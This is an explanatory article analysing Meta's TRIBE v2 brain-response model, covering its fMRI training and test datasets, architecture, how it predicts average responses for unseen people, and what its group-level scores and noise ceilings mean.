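# TRIBE v2: how well Meta's brain-response model predicts unseen people, languages and tasks

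## What did Meta claim, and on what data does the claim rest?

TRIBE v2 is an AI model that predicts how the human brain responds to video, sound and language. Given a film clip, an audio recording or a text, it estimates, second by second, the activity a brain scanner would show in someone watching or listening. Researchers at FAIR, Meta's AI research laboratory, built the model, and Meta released it on 26 March 2026. The name is short for "trimodal brain encoder", after the three kinds of input.

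Neuroscientists normally need new brain recordings for every experiment, which makes their work slow and expensive. A model could let them try out an idea on a computer before booking a scanner, if its predictions held beyond the recordings it learned from. Meta announced that TRIBE v2's predictions hold for people, languages and tasks absent from those recordings.

### What fMRI measures

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures changes in blood oxygen, not the firing of neurons itself. When a patch of brain becomes more active, fresh blood flows to it and the local oxygen level changes. Blood with oxygen and blood without it have slightly different magnetic properties, so a scanner can follow the change from outside the skull. Researchers call this measurement the blood-oxygen-level-dependent (BOLD) signal.

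The signal is slow. It peaks about five seconds after the event that triggers it and blurs together events that happen close to one another, so it cannot follow the firing of neurons, which happens on a scale of milliseconds. It is also noisy, because heartbeats, head movements and the machine itself disturb it. Researchers therefore average the recordings of many people to find out how brains typically respond to a stimulus.

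Brains differ in size and folding, so researchers map each recording onto a standard brain surface before comparing them. TRIBE v2 uses a surface with 20,484 points, called vertices, and predicts one value per vertex per second. It also predicts activity in 8,802 voxels (small cubes of tissue) in eight regions deep in the brain, including the hippocampus and the amygdala. For scoring, Meta's researchers often use parcels, which are named patches of many vertices. The atlas they use divides the surface into 360 parcels.

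### What an encoding model does

An encoding model predicts brain activity from a stimulus. To build one, researchers usually feed the stimulus to an existing AI model, such as a language model, and extract its embedding, the list of numbers that represents the stimulus in that model. They then fit weights that convert the embedding into a predicted signal at one point in one person's brain.

In *TRIBE*, Meta's team (d'Ascoli, Rapin and colleagues, 2025) argued that this recipe has three weaknesses. It assumes a simple linear relationship between embeddings and brain activity, it usually treats each person separately and so ignores what brains have in common, and it usually handles only one kind of input. The team instead trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, on several people at once and on video, sound and text together.

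The first version, now called TRIBE v1, was trained on data from four people and predicted activity in 1,000 parcels of the brain. It placed first among 263 teams in Algonauts 2025, a contest in predicting brain responses to films. Meta's researchers never tested it on anyone else and named the small number of participants as a limitation.

### How researchers score a prediction

Suppose the model predicts the signal in one parcel during a ten-minute clip, and a scanner measures the real signal in someone who watches it. That gives two curves of 600 values each. The standard score is the Pearson correlation between them:

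r = Σ(pₜ − p̄)(mₜ − m̄) / √[Σ(pₜ − p̄)² × Σ(mₜ − m̄)²]

Here p is the predicted signal, m is the measured one, the sums run over the seconds t, and a bar marks the mean over the clip. The result is 1 if the two curves rise and fall in exact proportion and near 0 if they are unrelated. Because the formula subtracts the means and divides out the size of the swings, a prediction with perfect timing but a tenth of the true amplitude still scores 1. A high correlation is therefore evidence of when activity rises in a given place, but not of how strongly. Meta's researchers compute r for each person and each parcel and average the results to get the encoding score.

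Encoding scores look low to newcomers. TRIBE v1, for example, won its contest with a correlation of 0.2146. Even a perfect model would score below 1, because the recordings contain noise that no model could predict. Researchers estimate this noise by showing people the same film twice. If the two recordings correlate at ρ, the best score a perfect model could reach, called the noise ceiling, is √(2 / (1 + 1/ρ)), or about 0.58 when ρ is 0.2. TRIBE v1 reached 0.54 of its ceiling on average, which d'Ascoli and colleagues described as 54% of the explainable variance. But explained variance is proportional to the square of the correlation, so the share is closer to 30%.

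The scores of the two versions are not directly comparable, because d'Ascoli, Rapin and colleagues (2026) removed slow drifts from the recordings before training and testing TRIBE v2, and this was not done to the contest data. They report in *A foundation model of vision, audition, and language for in-silico neuroscience* that the network, which takes in 100 seconds of stimulus at a time, could use such drifts to raise its score in brain areas that are otherwise hard to predict. Removing the drifts lowers the scores but makes them more trustworthy.

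### The announcement and the paper

In *Introducing TRIBE v2* (2026), Meta called the model a "digital twin of human neural activity" and said that it enabled "zero-shot predictions for new subjects, languages, and tasks". In machine learning, a zero-shot prediction is one for a kind of case that was missing from the training examples. For TRIBE v2, the term applies only to brain data, meaning that the model was not trained on scans from the new person, language or task. The three AI models that supply its embeddings had already been trained on large collections of text, sound and video, and Meta left them unchanged. In fine-tuning, by contrast, researchers train the finished model a little further on new data, such as half an hour of a new person's scans.

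The announcement is a two-minute read and contains no test scores. The scores are in the paper, which Meta released the same day with the code, the trained model and a demonstration website. The paper's current version dates from 7 May 2026. It describes the datasets and the scoring, compares TRIBE v2 with a linear model given the same embeddings, and reports tests on people outside the training data and simulations of classic brain experiments. It also describes limits that the announcement omits. The model has no input for touch, smell or balance, and it treats the brain as a passive observer.

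In the abstract on Meta's publications page, Banville, King and colleagues (2026) claim accurate predictions for "novel stimuli, tasks and subjects". The claim about new languages appears only in the announcement, so it has weaker support than the claims about people and tasks.

Another number in Meta's announcement, a 70-fold increase in resolution over similar models, is hard to reconcile with the paper. The Decoder's *Meta's new AI model predicts how your brain reacts* compares 70,000 voxels for TRIBE v2 with 1,000 for TRIBE v1, which would explain the figure. But the 20,484 vertices and 8,802 deep voxels in the paper add up to 29,286 outputs, about 29 times as many as TRIBE v1 had.

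### Eight datasets, two roles

Meta's researchers used eight existing fMRI datasets and did no new scanning. They trained the model on four of the datasets and kept the other four for testing. The figures in the table come from d'Ascoli and colleagues, except for the hours per person, which are the total hours divided by the number of people.

| Dataset | Role | People | fMRI hours | Hours per person | Stimulus |
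|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Courtois NeuroMod | Training | 4 | 268.7 | 67.2 | The series *Friends* and four films |
| BoldMoments | Training | 10 | 61.9 | 6.2 | Three-second video clips with sound but no speech |
| Lebel2023 | Training | 8 | 85.8 | 10.7 | Stories from *The Moth* podcast |
| Wen2017 | Training | 3 | 35.2 | 11.7 | Short silent video clips |
| All training data | | 25 | 451.6 | 18.1 | |
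| Naturalistic Neuroimaging Database (NNDb) | Testing | 86 | 160.6 | 1.9 | One of ten full-length films |
| Le Petit Prince (LPP) | Testing | 112 | 180.2 | 1.6 | *The Little Prince*, read aloud |
| Narratives | Testing | 321 | 146.6 | 0.5 | Spoken stories |
| Human Connectome Project (HCP) | Testing | 176 | 178.7 | 1.0 | About an hour of film |
| All test data | | 695 | 666.1 | 1.0 | |

The training data are deep: few people, many hours each. The test data are broad, with hundreds of people who each spent an hour or so in the scanner. Meta's researchers had two reasons for this division. Earlier work had found that encoding models learn better from deep datasets, and a reliable average response, against which they wanted to test the model, takes many people. (For HCP the paper gives 176 people in one place and 167 in another. Only 176 fits the total of 695.)

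TRIBE v2 was trained on 25 people, and four of them supply about 60% of the training hours. These four watched *Friends* and a handful of films. Whatever the model has learned about people's brains in general therefore comes largely from them.

Many readers have mistakenly concluded that Meta trained the model on more than 700 people. The Decoder reported that Meta used more than 1,000 hours of recordings from 720 people for training, and heise online's *Meta FAIR* also puts the number of people at more than 700. The documentation of an outside software package, Brain Encoding Response Generator's *fmri-dascoli_2026-tribe_v2*, lists 25 people under "Training data" and 720 under "Performance". Meta's own wording makes the mistake easy. In the announcement, Meta says it drew on "a massive dataset of more than 700 healthy volunteers", and the abstract has a similar phrase about 720 subjects.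 Meta doesn't specify in either place whose recordings it used for training and whose for testing.

The correct number of training participants is 25. In an appendix comparing the two versions of TRIBE, d'Ascoli and colleagues state that they used 25 participants for training and 695 participants from four held-out studies for testing. If Meta had trained the model on all 720 people, it would have had no unseen people left to test it on, and so no evidence for its claim about new subjects. The researchers did use scans of the test participants for further training in a separate fine-tuning experiment, but the zero-shot results do not depend on it.

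Outside researchers can test only the public version of the model, and a good score on one of the four test sets would mean little if Meta had trained that version on all eight datasets. Meta uploaded the public version's weights, the numbers that make up the trained network, to Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. The readme file there, *TRIBE v2*, does not say which datasets Meta used for training, only that predictions are for the "average" subject. But the configuration file that Meta uploaded with the weights lists four studies, the same four as in the table, and 25 participants by their codes. It does not list NNDb, LPP, Narratives or HCP, so outside tests on those four datasets, or on newer ones, use data that the public model has not been fitted to.

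The paper describes training in batches of 16 with a learned embedding for each participant, but the same configuration file sets the batch size to 8 and switches the participant embedding off. The public model may therefore be similar but not identical to the one behind the published scores, and small discrepancies between Meta's numbers and those of other groups need not mean that anyone has made an error.

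### Three meanings of "new"

Meta's sentence about new subjects, languages and tasks joins three claims that rest on different data.

The claim about new people rests on by far the most data, from 695 participants in the four test datasets. TRIBE v2 has a separate output layer for each of the 25 people it was trained on. For everyone else, it uses one shared layer that gives the same prediction for each person. Like the training participants, the new people watched films or listened to stories in the scanner, but the films and stories were different.

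There is much less evidence for new languages. The configuration file sets English as the transcript language for all the training data, so any other language would be new to the part of the model trained on brain recordings. The most relevant of the eight datasets is LPP, which contains recordings of people listening to the same book in different languages. Meta's researchers included LPP in their tests but published no separate scores by language.

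Meta uses "new task" to mean a new way of presenting stimuli. In psychology, a task is usually something a participant does, such as pressing a button when a certain letter appears or holding a list of numbers in memory, but TRIBE v2 receives only what a person sees and hears and cannot represent a decision or a movement. Films and podcasts flow continuously and mix many kinds of content, while a classic laboratory experiment might show a single photograph of a face for one second, followed by a pause. To test the model on such material, d'Ascoli and colleagues used a ninth dataset that is missing from their list of eight, the Individual Brain Charting dataset. It is a large battery of standard experiments that researchers use to locate the brain areas for faces, places, speech and so on. They fed the model the stimuli from several of these experiments and compared the brain maps it produced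 with maps from real participants. This test measures how well the model predicts where in the brain two conditions differ, while the test on new people measures how well it predicts changes in a signal over time.

### Everything changes at once

Even the well-supported claim about new people rests on tests that changed more than the person. All 695 test participants come from studies that contributed nothing to training, so the stimulus was also new, and usually the scanner was too. HCP used a scanner with a magnetic field of 7 tesla, while all the training data come from 3-tesla scanners. Data preparation also varied. Meta received most of the datasets already processed by the original research teams, each in its own way, and the NNDb recordings were aligned to a template brain that none of the training studies used.

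TRIBE v1's results in the Algonauts contest give an idea of how much one of these factors, the film being watched, can matter. In the first phase, the model predicted four participants' responses to a new season of *Friends*, a series it had trained on, and its average score was 0.3195. In the second phase, the participants were the same but the films were of unfamiliar kinds, and the average fell by a third, to 0.2146. For a silent Charlie Chaplin film, it was 0.1686. The drop between phases was larger than the gap between the best-predicted and worst-predicted participants on *Friends*, whose scores were 0.3419 and 0.2775.

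Meta's tests of TRIBE v2 cover two situations. In the first, the model predicts how people from its training studies respond to clips it was not trained on. In the second, the person, the study and the stimulus are all new. An informative test in between would leave one of the four *Friends* viewers out of training and predict that person's response to the same episodes, so that any loss of accuracy would be due to the person alone. Without such a test, a good score on the 695 new people is if anything more impressive, because several things changed at once, but a poor score is harder to interpret. It could come from an unusual brain, an unusual film, or a scanner and processing method unlike those in the training data.

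## How does the model predict a brain it has never seen?

TRIBE v2 receives the film, recording or text but no information about a new person, so it makes the same prediction for every new person. Meta's researchers trained the last layer of the network in a way that makes this prediction an estimate of people's average response.

### From a film clip to embeddings

In a 100-second example clip, a woman opens a door at second 40 and says "You're late." Three existing AI models, one for text, one for sound and one for video, each produce an embedding for every half-second of the clip.

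The text model is Llama-3.2-3B, one of Meta's language models. It receives each word of the transcript together with the 1,024 words before it, so "late" gets a different embedding in "the late king" than in "the late train". If several words fall within the same half-second, TRIBE v2 adds their embeddings. In tests of TRIBE v1, d'Ascoli and colleagues found that scores kept rising as they lengthened the context to 1,024 words. TRIBE v2 also accepts written text. According to Meta's readme, the software converts the text to speech, then transcribes it to find out when each word occurs.

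For sound, TRIBE v2 uses Wav2Vec-Bert-2.0, a speech model that processes audio in 60-second pieces. Its embedding for second 40 reflects the audio both before and after that moment. The video model, V-JEPA 2, uses only the preceding four seconds, from which it takes 64 frames.

V-JEPA 2 divides the picture into small patches and produces an embedding for each. TRIBE v2 averages these embeddings into one, which discards information about position. Whether a door is on the left or the right of the screen makes little difference to the average. d'Ascoli and colleagues did this to keep the data manageable in size. They expected it to harm predictions in early visual areas, where neighbouring points on the cortex respond to neighbouring points in the field of view. *An In-Silico Audit of Topographic Organization in a Multimodal Brain-Response Model* (Strawa, 2026) indeed found no left–right or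 angular map of the visual field in the model's output.

Each of the three AI models has many layers. Earlier layers tend to represent simple features such as edges or pitch, and later ones more abstract content. TRIBE v2 groups each model's layers, averages within each group, joins the averages and compresses them to 384 numbers. Combining text, sound and video gives 3 × 384 = 1,152 numbers for every half-second of the clip.

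### From embeddings to a brain signal

The clip is now 200 such lists, which an eight-layer transformer combines. In each layer, a mechanism called attention updates the list for every half-second with a weighted sum of information from all the others. The weights depend on the content, and eight "heads" compute separate sets of weights in parallel. The predicted response to "You're late" can therefore depend on a shot of a clock half a minute earlier.

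In the public version of TRIBE v2, attention runs in both directions, so the model's prediction for one moment can also use later scenes that a viewer would not have seen yet. The model therefore predicts the recorded signal statistically, without simulating how a brain follows a film in real time.

The model averages the transformer's output over neighbouring half-seconds to get one list of numbers per second. An output layer then multiplies each list by a table of weights to produce 20,484 values, one per vertex. Meta's researchers treated the 8,802 deep voxels as a separate set of targets. The public version predicts only the cortical surface.

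The BOLD signal lags the stimulus by about five seconds, so the model predicts seconds 0 to 100 of a scan from seconds −5 to 95 of the stimulus. The door that opens at second 40 therefore lines up with the brain signal at second 45. The delay is not exactly five seconds everywhere, but the transformer can adjust for small differences because it also receives the neighbouring seconds of the stimulus.

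At first, the weights are random and so are the predictions. Training consists of comparing predictions with real scans and adjusting the weights to reduce the mean squared error:

MSE = (1/N) × Σ(m − p)²

Here m is a measured value, p is the predicted one, and N is the number of values compared. Meta's researchers first rescaled the signal at each vertex to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 in each scanning session. Each error is therefore measured relative to how much the signal at that vertex normally varies.

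Minimizing squared error also shrinks the predictions. If a prediction correlates with the measured signal at r, the error is smallest when the predicted swings are r times as large as the measured ones. At a correlation of 0.3, which is respectable in this field, the best predictions swing only 30% as much as the measured signal. A small predicted response can therefore mean that the response is hard to predict rather than weak.

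Computing the embeddings took 24 hours on 128 graphics processors, and training then took less than a day on one. Nearly all the computing therefore went into running AI models that had never been fitted to brain scans.

### Podcasts and silent films

Meta's researchers used modality dropout to prepare the model for stimuli that lack some inputs, such as podcasts, which have no picture, and silent films, which have no sound. During training, the code zeroes out each of the three inputs with probability 0.3 and draws again if all three would be zero. The model therefore gets all three inputs in about 35% of training examples, two in 45% and only one in 19%. The procedure also keeps the model from relying too heavily on one kind of input.

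Outside researchers depend on this feature. Moussa and Toneva (2026) set the video input to zero when they tested TRIBE v2 on spoken stories in *RABBiT*.

Modality dropout may lead the model to predict activity in visual areas that someone listening to a podcast in the dark would not have. When the code blanks out the video of a *Friends* episode, the scan still contains the visual response, because the person in the scanner saw the picture. The model therefore learns, in part, to predict visual activity from a soundtrack. The podcast recordings in the training data, in which people had nothing to watch, should reduce this error, but there are three times as many hours of *Friends* and films.

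### An output layer for each person, and one for everyone else

People's brains differ in how strongly each area responds and in exactly where it lies. TRIBE v2 therefore has a personal output layer for each of its 25 people, which turns the output of a shared transformer into that person's brain signal. Together, these layers form the subject block. When the model trains on a scan from the third *Friends* viewer, it adjusts that viewer's layer along with the transformer.

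The idea of a "subject layer" comes from earlier work on decoding speech from brain recordings, the reverse of what TRIBE v2 does. *Decoding speech perception from non-invasive brain recordings* (Défossez, Caucheteux and colleagues, 2022) used one with magnetic and electrical recordings. Without it, average decoding accuracy across four datasets fell from 47.5% to 30.2%. People evidently differ enough that ignoring those differences makes a model much less accurate.

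The subject block has no layer for a new person, so Meta's researchers added a shared 26th layer, called the unseen-subject layer. During training, the model has a 0.1 probability of using this layer instead of the person's own. Meta's code documentation page *neuraltrain.models.common.SubjectLayers* describes this as replacing the person's index with that of a shared "dropout subject".

The shared layer receives only one training example in ten, but it can still cover most of the data because the choice is random and the model goes through the data up to 15 times. Over 15 passes, a given stretch of film has a 79% chance of reaching the shared layer at least once (1 − 0.9¹⁵). The transformer benefits too, because its output for those examples has to be useful without any correction for the individual person.

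The shared layer works as intended only if no information about the person reaches it by another route. None does in the public version, because the participant embedding is off and everything before the output layer is identical for everyone. The version in the paper does use that embedding, and d'Ascoli and colleagues do not explain what replaces it for a new person.

### Why the shared layer predicts an average

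Suppose three people watch the same four seconds of film and a scanner records their responses at one vertex. The numbers below are invented.

| | Second 1 | Second 2 | Second 3 | Second 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person A | 0.0 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| Person B | 0.0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.0 |
| Person C | 0.6 | −0.3 | 0.0 | 0.9 |
| Mean | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.3 |

The shared layer receives the same input for all three people and so must give all three the same value. At second 2, it could side with the majority and predict 1.05, halfway between A and B. The squared errors would then add up to 1.87, mostly because of C. If it predicts the mean, 0.6, they add up to 1.26, and no other value does better. The reason is an identity that holds for any number of people n, with responses yᵢ, mean response ȳ and a common prediction c:

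Σ(yᵢ − c)² = Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)² + n(c − ȳ)²

The first term on the right measures how much people differ from one another, and no common prediction can reduce it. The second term is zero only when c equals the mean, so training pushes the shared layer towards the mean response. At second 2 that mean is 0.6, although nobody in the table had that response.

Such a prediction fits some people better than others. In the example, the mean curve correlates at 0.95 with A and with B, but at −0.90 with C, whose signal falls when the others' rises. TRIBE v2 cannot identify which kind of person is in the scanner.

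Noise drops out in the same way, because the model cannot learn something that has no consistent relationship to the film. This leaves the part of the response that follows the stimulus and recurs across people.

With real data, the shared layer approaches an average of only some of the 25 people for any given stimulus, because the four training studies used different stimuli. For an episode of *Friends*, it approaches the mean of four people. For podcasts, it approaches the mean of at most eight, and of only three for 57 of the 84 stories. People with more hours in the scanner contribute more training examples and so have more influence, which makes the result closer to an average over hours of scanning than over people. It is informative about a new group only if that group's average resembles the average of these few volunteers.

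The "average_subjects" setting in the code selects the shared layer, as *tribev2 0.0.2*, an outside translation of the code into the programming language Rust, shows. With this setting, the code ignores the participant's identity and, despite the setting's name, does not average the 25 personal layers.

The public model predicts only the average response. According to *tribev2 0.0.2*, the released weights contain a single output layer, and the file size supports this. One layer in the public version has 2,048 × 20,484 weights, about 42 million. In the usual format, 26 such layers would take up more than 4 gigabytes, but the whole file is only 0.7 gigabytes. Users therefore cannot get individual predictions even for the *Friends* viewers. *Boosting Brain-to-Image Decoding with TRIBE v2 Data Augmentation* (2026), a study that uses the model to generate artificial scans, describes the default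 output as "population-level responses".

RABBiT, the model that Moussa and Toneva built, reaches a group prediction by another route. It is a smaller model for speech only, trained on six people, and it writes each person's response as the sum of two parts:

response of person s = shared part + deviation of person s

Both parts depend on the stimulus. For a new person, RABBiT uses the average deviation of its six training participants, so it too gives every new listener the same prediction. Any model that receives only the stimulus has this limit. To predict how one person differs from the rest, a model needs data about that person, and fine-tuning uses such data for this purpose.

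### What the linear baseline tests

A score is hard to interpret without a simpler model for comparison, so d'Ascoli and colleagues built one by replacing the transformer with a linear convolution. This baseline compresses the embeddings, takes a weighted sum of them over nine consecutive time points and projects the result onto the brain. All three steps are linear. The weights in the sum stay the same throughout the film, and the time points are again offset by five seconds from the stimulus.

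The researchers trained the baseline with the same embeddings and data as TRIBE v2, but for up to 30 passes instead of 15 because it learned more slowly. Even this simple model did better when trained on all participants together than on each one separately.

Since both models receive the same embeddings, any advantage of TRIBE v2 must come from how it processes them. Its transformer covers 100 seconds instead of the convolution's nine, can represent nonlinear relationships, and can give more weight to some moments than to others depending on their content. The comparison does not show which of these differences matters most. Testing a linear model with a longer window would help separate the effect of window length from the other two.

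The baseline also differs slightly from the usual method. Most laboratories typically fit encoding models by ridge regression, which penalizes large weights to keep the model from fitting noise. Meta's researchers trained TRIBE v2 without this penalty and say they trained the baseline under the same conditions. A carefully tuned ridge model might have come closer to TRIBE v2, especially for people with little data.

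### What comes from the AI models and what from the scans

TRIBE v2 can predict responses to a new film mainly because it uses Llama, Wav2Vec-Bert and V-JEPA 2, which stay frozen (unchanged) during its training. Suppose the film shows a man missing his flight. Nobody in the training data watched that scene, but its embeddings resemble those of other scenes with worried people, airports or apologies. The three models learned these similarities in their own earlier training, so TRIBE v2 did not have to learn them from the brain data.

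The model learns the rest from the scans: how to compress and combine the embeddings, and which patterns go with activity at each vertex. Applying this to a new person also depends on the standard brain surface, where a given vertex, such as vertex 5,000, lies in roughly the same anatomical place in everyone. Otherwise, a shared output layer would average activity from unrelated parts of the cortex.

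Tests of TRIBE v1 on its four participants give a rough idea of how much the transformer and other people's data contribute. d'Ascoli and colleagues measured an encoding score of 0.31 for the full model and 0.23 without the transformer, so a simpler mapping from the frozen embeddings was enough for about three quarters of the score. Training a separate model for each person lowered the full model's score only to 0.29. Other people's data therefore add little for someone with more than 60 hours of scans, but the model has to rely on them entirely for a new person, who has no scans.

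Meta's researchers kept the AI models frozen because they believed this makes predictions more robust for unfamiliar material. Results from other models are mixed. RABBiT's designers adjusted their speech model to the brain data, and when Moussa and Toneva froze it instead, the score for new listeners dropped to about 60% of its former value. But *Concept Generalization in Visual Brain Decoding via Encoder-Generated fMRI* (2026) reports no such loss for a model of responses to images. In that study, researchers used the model's predictions to train a system that reconstructs pictures from brain activity, then measured how many objects the system recovered from categories missing from part of the training. The score was 0.222 with an adjusted vision model and 0.239 with a frozen one, a difference too small to matter.

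The AI models that the two systems build on may explain the contrast. RABBiT starts from a small network trained on the sound of audiobooks. That network probably represents meaning poorly, so brain data can improve it a lot. TRIBE v2 already gets information about meaning from Llama, so it may lose less by leaving its AI models frozen, but nobody has tested this on TRIBE v2.

### An older way to connect brains

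Neuroscientists had a method for relating one person's brain activity to another's long before TRIBE v2. In hyperalignment, which James Haxby and colleagues introduced in 2011, several people watch the same film in a scanner. Each person's recording forms a table X with a row for every moment and a column for every voxel. The method then looks for a rotation R of each table that brings the rows as close as possible to a common table M:

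minimize Σ‖XᵢRᵢ − M‖²

A rotation here mixes the voxels without changing the distances between patterns of activity. If two people represent the same scenes with differently arranged voxels, hyperalignment can find the match, whereas anatomical alignment alone would blur it.

The method works only because row 40 refers to the same moment of the same film in every table. A new participant must therefore be scanned while watching material that the others have watched. d'Ascoli and colleagues describe this requirement as the main difference from their model. In TRIBE v2, embeddings replace the shared film. A podcast listener and a *Friends* viewer have no stimulus in common, but the same AI models and the same transformer process both stimuli, so training can combine information from the two scans.

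Hyperalignment translates between existing recordings and preserves what is particular about each person's brain, but on its own it cannot predict the response to a new film. TRIBE v2 can do this without new scans, but it matches new people to the training participants by anatomy alone, so any fine pattern whose position varies from one brain to the next tends to disappear in the average.

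## How well does it predict the average response of new people?

Meta's claim that TRIBE v2 makes zero-shot predictions for "new subjects" is based on a test against group averages. The model gives every new person the same prediction, so d'Ascoli and colleagues compared that prediction with the average response of many people to the same film or story. The prediction followed the group average more closely than most participants' own scans did. However, a single fMRI scan is a weak benchmark, and a model can outperform it while missing most of what the group has in common.

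### Measuring a model against people

Suppose N people watch the same film. At each place v on the cortex, researchers average the N signals second by second, which gives the group-average response ȳ. They correlate the model's prediction p with this average over time and then take the mean over all places:

R_group = mean over v of corr(pᵥ, ȳᵥ)

R_group is hard to interpret on its own, so d'Ascoli and colleagues compared it with how well each participant's own recording correlated with the group's response. They called this correlation the participant's "group-predictivity"; other researchers call it inter-subject correlation. If a participant scores 0.2 and the model scores 0.4, the model's prediction matches the group's response better than that participant's scan does.

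The paper defines group-predictivity in two slightly different ways. The main text compares a person's response with the group response, while a figure caption compares it with the average of everyone else in the cohort. Leaving the person out is fairer, because an average that includes a person also includes that person's noise. This matters in small groups. In a group of nine, someone whose signal was unrelated to anyone else's would still correlate at about 0.33 (1/√9) with the nine-person average, but at zero with the average of the other eight. In a group as large as HCP's, the choice changes the score by only about 0.02.

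### Results in the four studies

In all four test studies, TRIBE v2's prediction was closer to the group average than most individual recordings were. In the text, d'Ascoli and colleagues give figures only for HCP, where R_group was near 0.4 and the median participant scored about half that. They show the scores for the other three studies in a bar chart.

| Study | Stimulus | People behind each average | TRIBE v2 against individuals |
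|---|---|---|---|
| HCP | Film | 176 | R_group near 0.4, about twice the median person |
| NNDb | Film | About 9 per film (86 people, ten films) | Better than most |
| Narratives | Spoken stories | 18 to 82 in seven of the stories | Better than most |
| Le Petit Prince | Audiobook | 49 for the English version | Better than most |

The same bar chart shows the linear baseline, also without numerical values, and d'Ascoli and colleagues do not discuss how it did on new people. They report that TRIBE v2 beat the baseline significantly on every dataset, but that comparison used people from the training studies. The abstract's "several-fold improvements in accuracy" over linear models could also mislead. The paper reports a two- to four-fold gain in its fine-tuning experiment, but the linear model there was trained from scratch on an hour or less of one person's scans, which makes it a much weaker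 baseline than a linear model trained on all 25 people. The text therefore does not show how much of the 0.4 on HCP a simpler model could reach with the same embeddings but no transformer.

### Why a single scan is easy to beat

A simple statistical model explains why a prediction can beat most people. Suppose each person's signal at one place on the cortex is the sum of two parts:

yᵢ = s + eᵢ

Here s is the signal everyone shares, and eᵢ is everything else in person i's signal, including scanner noise, heartbeats, daydreaming and any response specific to that person. We assume that eᵢ is unrelated from one person to the next. If each person's signal has a variance of 1 and s has a variance of ρ, then any two people's signals correlate at ρ.

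Averaging leaves the shared signal untouched and shrinks the rest. In the mean of N − 1 people, the variance of the second part falls from 1 − ρ to (1 − ρ)/(N − 1). The correlation between one person and the mean of the others is therefore

r_person = ρ / √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/(N − 1))

A perfect model would predict s exactly and add no noise of its own. Against the mean of all N people, it would score

r_perfect = √(ρ / (ρ + (1 − ρ)/N))

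Both formulas are special cases of a more general treatment in *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores* (Maier, Gruaz and colleagues, 2026), which also covers people whose brains express the shared signal differently.

HCP has 176 viewers, and the median viewer scores about 0.20. A correlation of ρ = 0.045 between any two viewers reproduces that score:

r_person = 0.045 / √(0.045 + 0.955/175) ≈ 0.20

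r_perfect = √(0.045 / (0.045 + 0.955/176)) ≈ 0.94

In this example, only 4.5% of the variance in one viewer's signal is shared with other viewers. The other 95.5% mostly cancels out when the signals of 176 people are averaged, so the average contains little noise. A typical viewer would score about 0.20 and a perfect model 0.94, so a model can beat most people and still be far from perfect. TRIBE v2's score of 0.4 is in the lower half of that range.

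The formulas also give the minimum a model needs to match a typical viewer's brain scan. The shared signal makes up a fraction ρ of one viewer's signal, so the model only has to explain that same fraction of the shared signal, here 4.5%.

The reason is that the scan contains one person's noise, which the prediction lacks. A heading in The Decoder likewise says that predictions carry less noise than actual brain scans. This does not mean the model has better information about human brains in general than a brain does. If researchers could scan one viewer hundreds of times, with a fresh response each time, and average the recordings, the noise would cancel there too, and that viewer's average would be much harder for the model to beat.

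### How much of the shared response does the model capture?

Dividing the model's score by the perfect score removes the effect of noise in the group average. For HCP, 0.40 / 0.94 gives a correlation of about 0.42 between the model's predictions and the response the viewers share. Squaring that correlation gives the share of variance explained, so on these assumptions TRIBE v2 explains about 18% of the variance in the shared response.

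TRIBE v2's prediction for this film is roughly as informative as scanning four or five volunteers once each. An average over four viewers would score about 0.38 against the rest of the group, and an average over five about 0.41. d'Ascoli and colleagues suggest using the model to pilot studies with films and stories, and a prediction of this quality is useful for that. A laboratory could compare several candidate clips on a computer and book the scanner for the most promising one. It would still need to scan people, since an average over 20 real viewers would score about 0.66.

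These figures are illustrative, because the example treats the whole cortex as one place, while real scores are averages over places that differ greatly in reliability. People watching a film respond alike in visual and auditory areas and much less alike elsewhere. Suppose ρ is 0.20 in one third of the cortex and 0.01 in the other two thirds. The average viewer would still score about 0.20, but the perfect score would fall to 0.86. A model that scored 0.8 in the reliable third and 0.2 elsewhere would average 0.4, like TRIBE v2. It would explain about 65% of the shared variance in the reliable third and 6% in the rest. A model that explained 18% of the shared variance everywhere could also average 0.4, but it would suit very different uses.

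The size of the group also affects R_group. The table applies the formulas to the same hypothetical model, which explains 18% of the shared variance, and changes only the number of people in the average.

| People in the group | Typical person | Model explaining 18% | Perfect model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 (average NNDb film) | 0.11 | 0.23 | 0.55 |
| 18 (smallest Narratives group in the table above) | 0.14 | 0.29 | 0.68 |
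| 49 (English Le Petit Prince) | 0.18 | 0.35 | 0.84 |
| 176 (HCP) | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.94 |

The model's score nearly doubles from the first row to the last, even though the model is equally good in every row. R_group values from studies of different sizes are therefore not directly comparable. NNDb could score lower even if TRIBE v2 predicted its films equally well, because an average over nine people still contains a lot of noise. The ratio of the model's score to the typical person's is more stable, at about two in every row.

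d'Ascoli and colleagues found the widest gap between model and individuals in the HCP dataset, and pointed out that it has the cleanest data, with the only 7-tesla scanner and the most recordings of each stimulus. A larger group widens the gap, from 0.12 with nine people to 0.20 with 176. A better scanner should narrow it, because cleaner recordings make each individual a better predictor of the group average. If they doubled ρ to 0.09, the typical viewer's score would rise from 0.20 to 0.29, and the model's only from 0.40 to 0.41. The number of viewers is therefore a more likely explanation for the wide gap than the scanner. The model may also work better on the HCP films.

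### Estimating the best possible score

Researchers commonly estimate the noise ceiling for a group average by splitting the participants at random into two halves and correlating the halves' mean responses. They then apply the Spearman–Brown correction, which adjusts for each half being noisier than the whole group. In the HCP example, two halves of 88 viewers would correlate at 0.81, and the correction would turn this into a ceiling of 0.94. d'Ascoli and colleagues do not state such a ceiling for their group scores, although it would be more informative than the comparison with individuals.

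Maier and colleagues tested the usual estimation methods with mathematics, simulated recordings and real data, including scans of 16 people who watched an episode of *Sherlock*. They found that the methods give ceilings that are too low when the recordings come from different people. Brains differ in anatomy and organization, so at the same place on the standard surface, a given response can be strong in one person and weak in another. The methods count part of this variation as noise. For group averages, the error shrinks as the group grows. With few participants, it can be large, and a model can then appear to be near its limit when it is not.

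Because only a lower bound on the ceiling is available in such cases, Maier and colleagues recommend reporting a range from the raw score to the score divided by the estimated ceiling. For HCP, the range would be 0.40 to 0.42 in the uniform example and 0.40 to 0.46 in the example with a reliable third. Both ranges are narrow, so with 176 viewers, noise in the target explains very little of the gap between TRIBE v2 and a perfect score. Most of the shortfall must come from the model.

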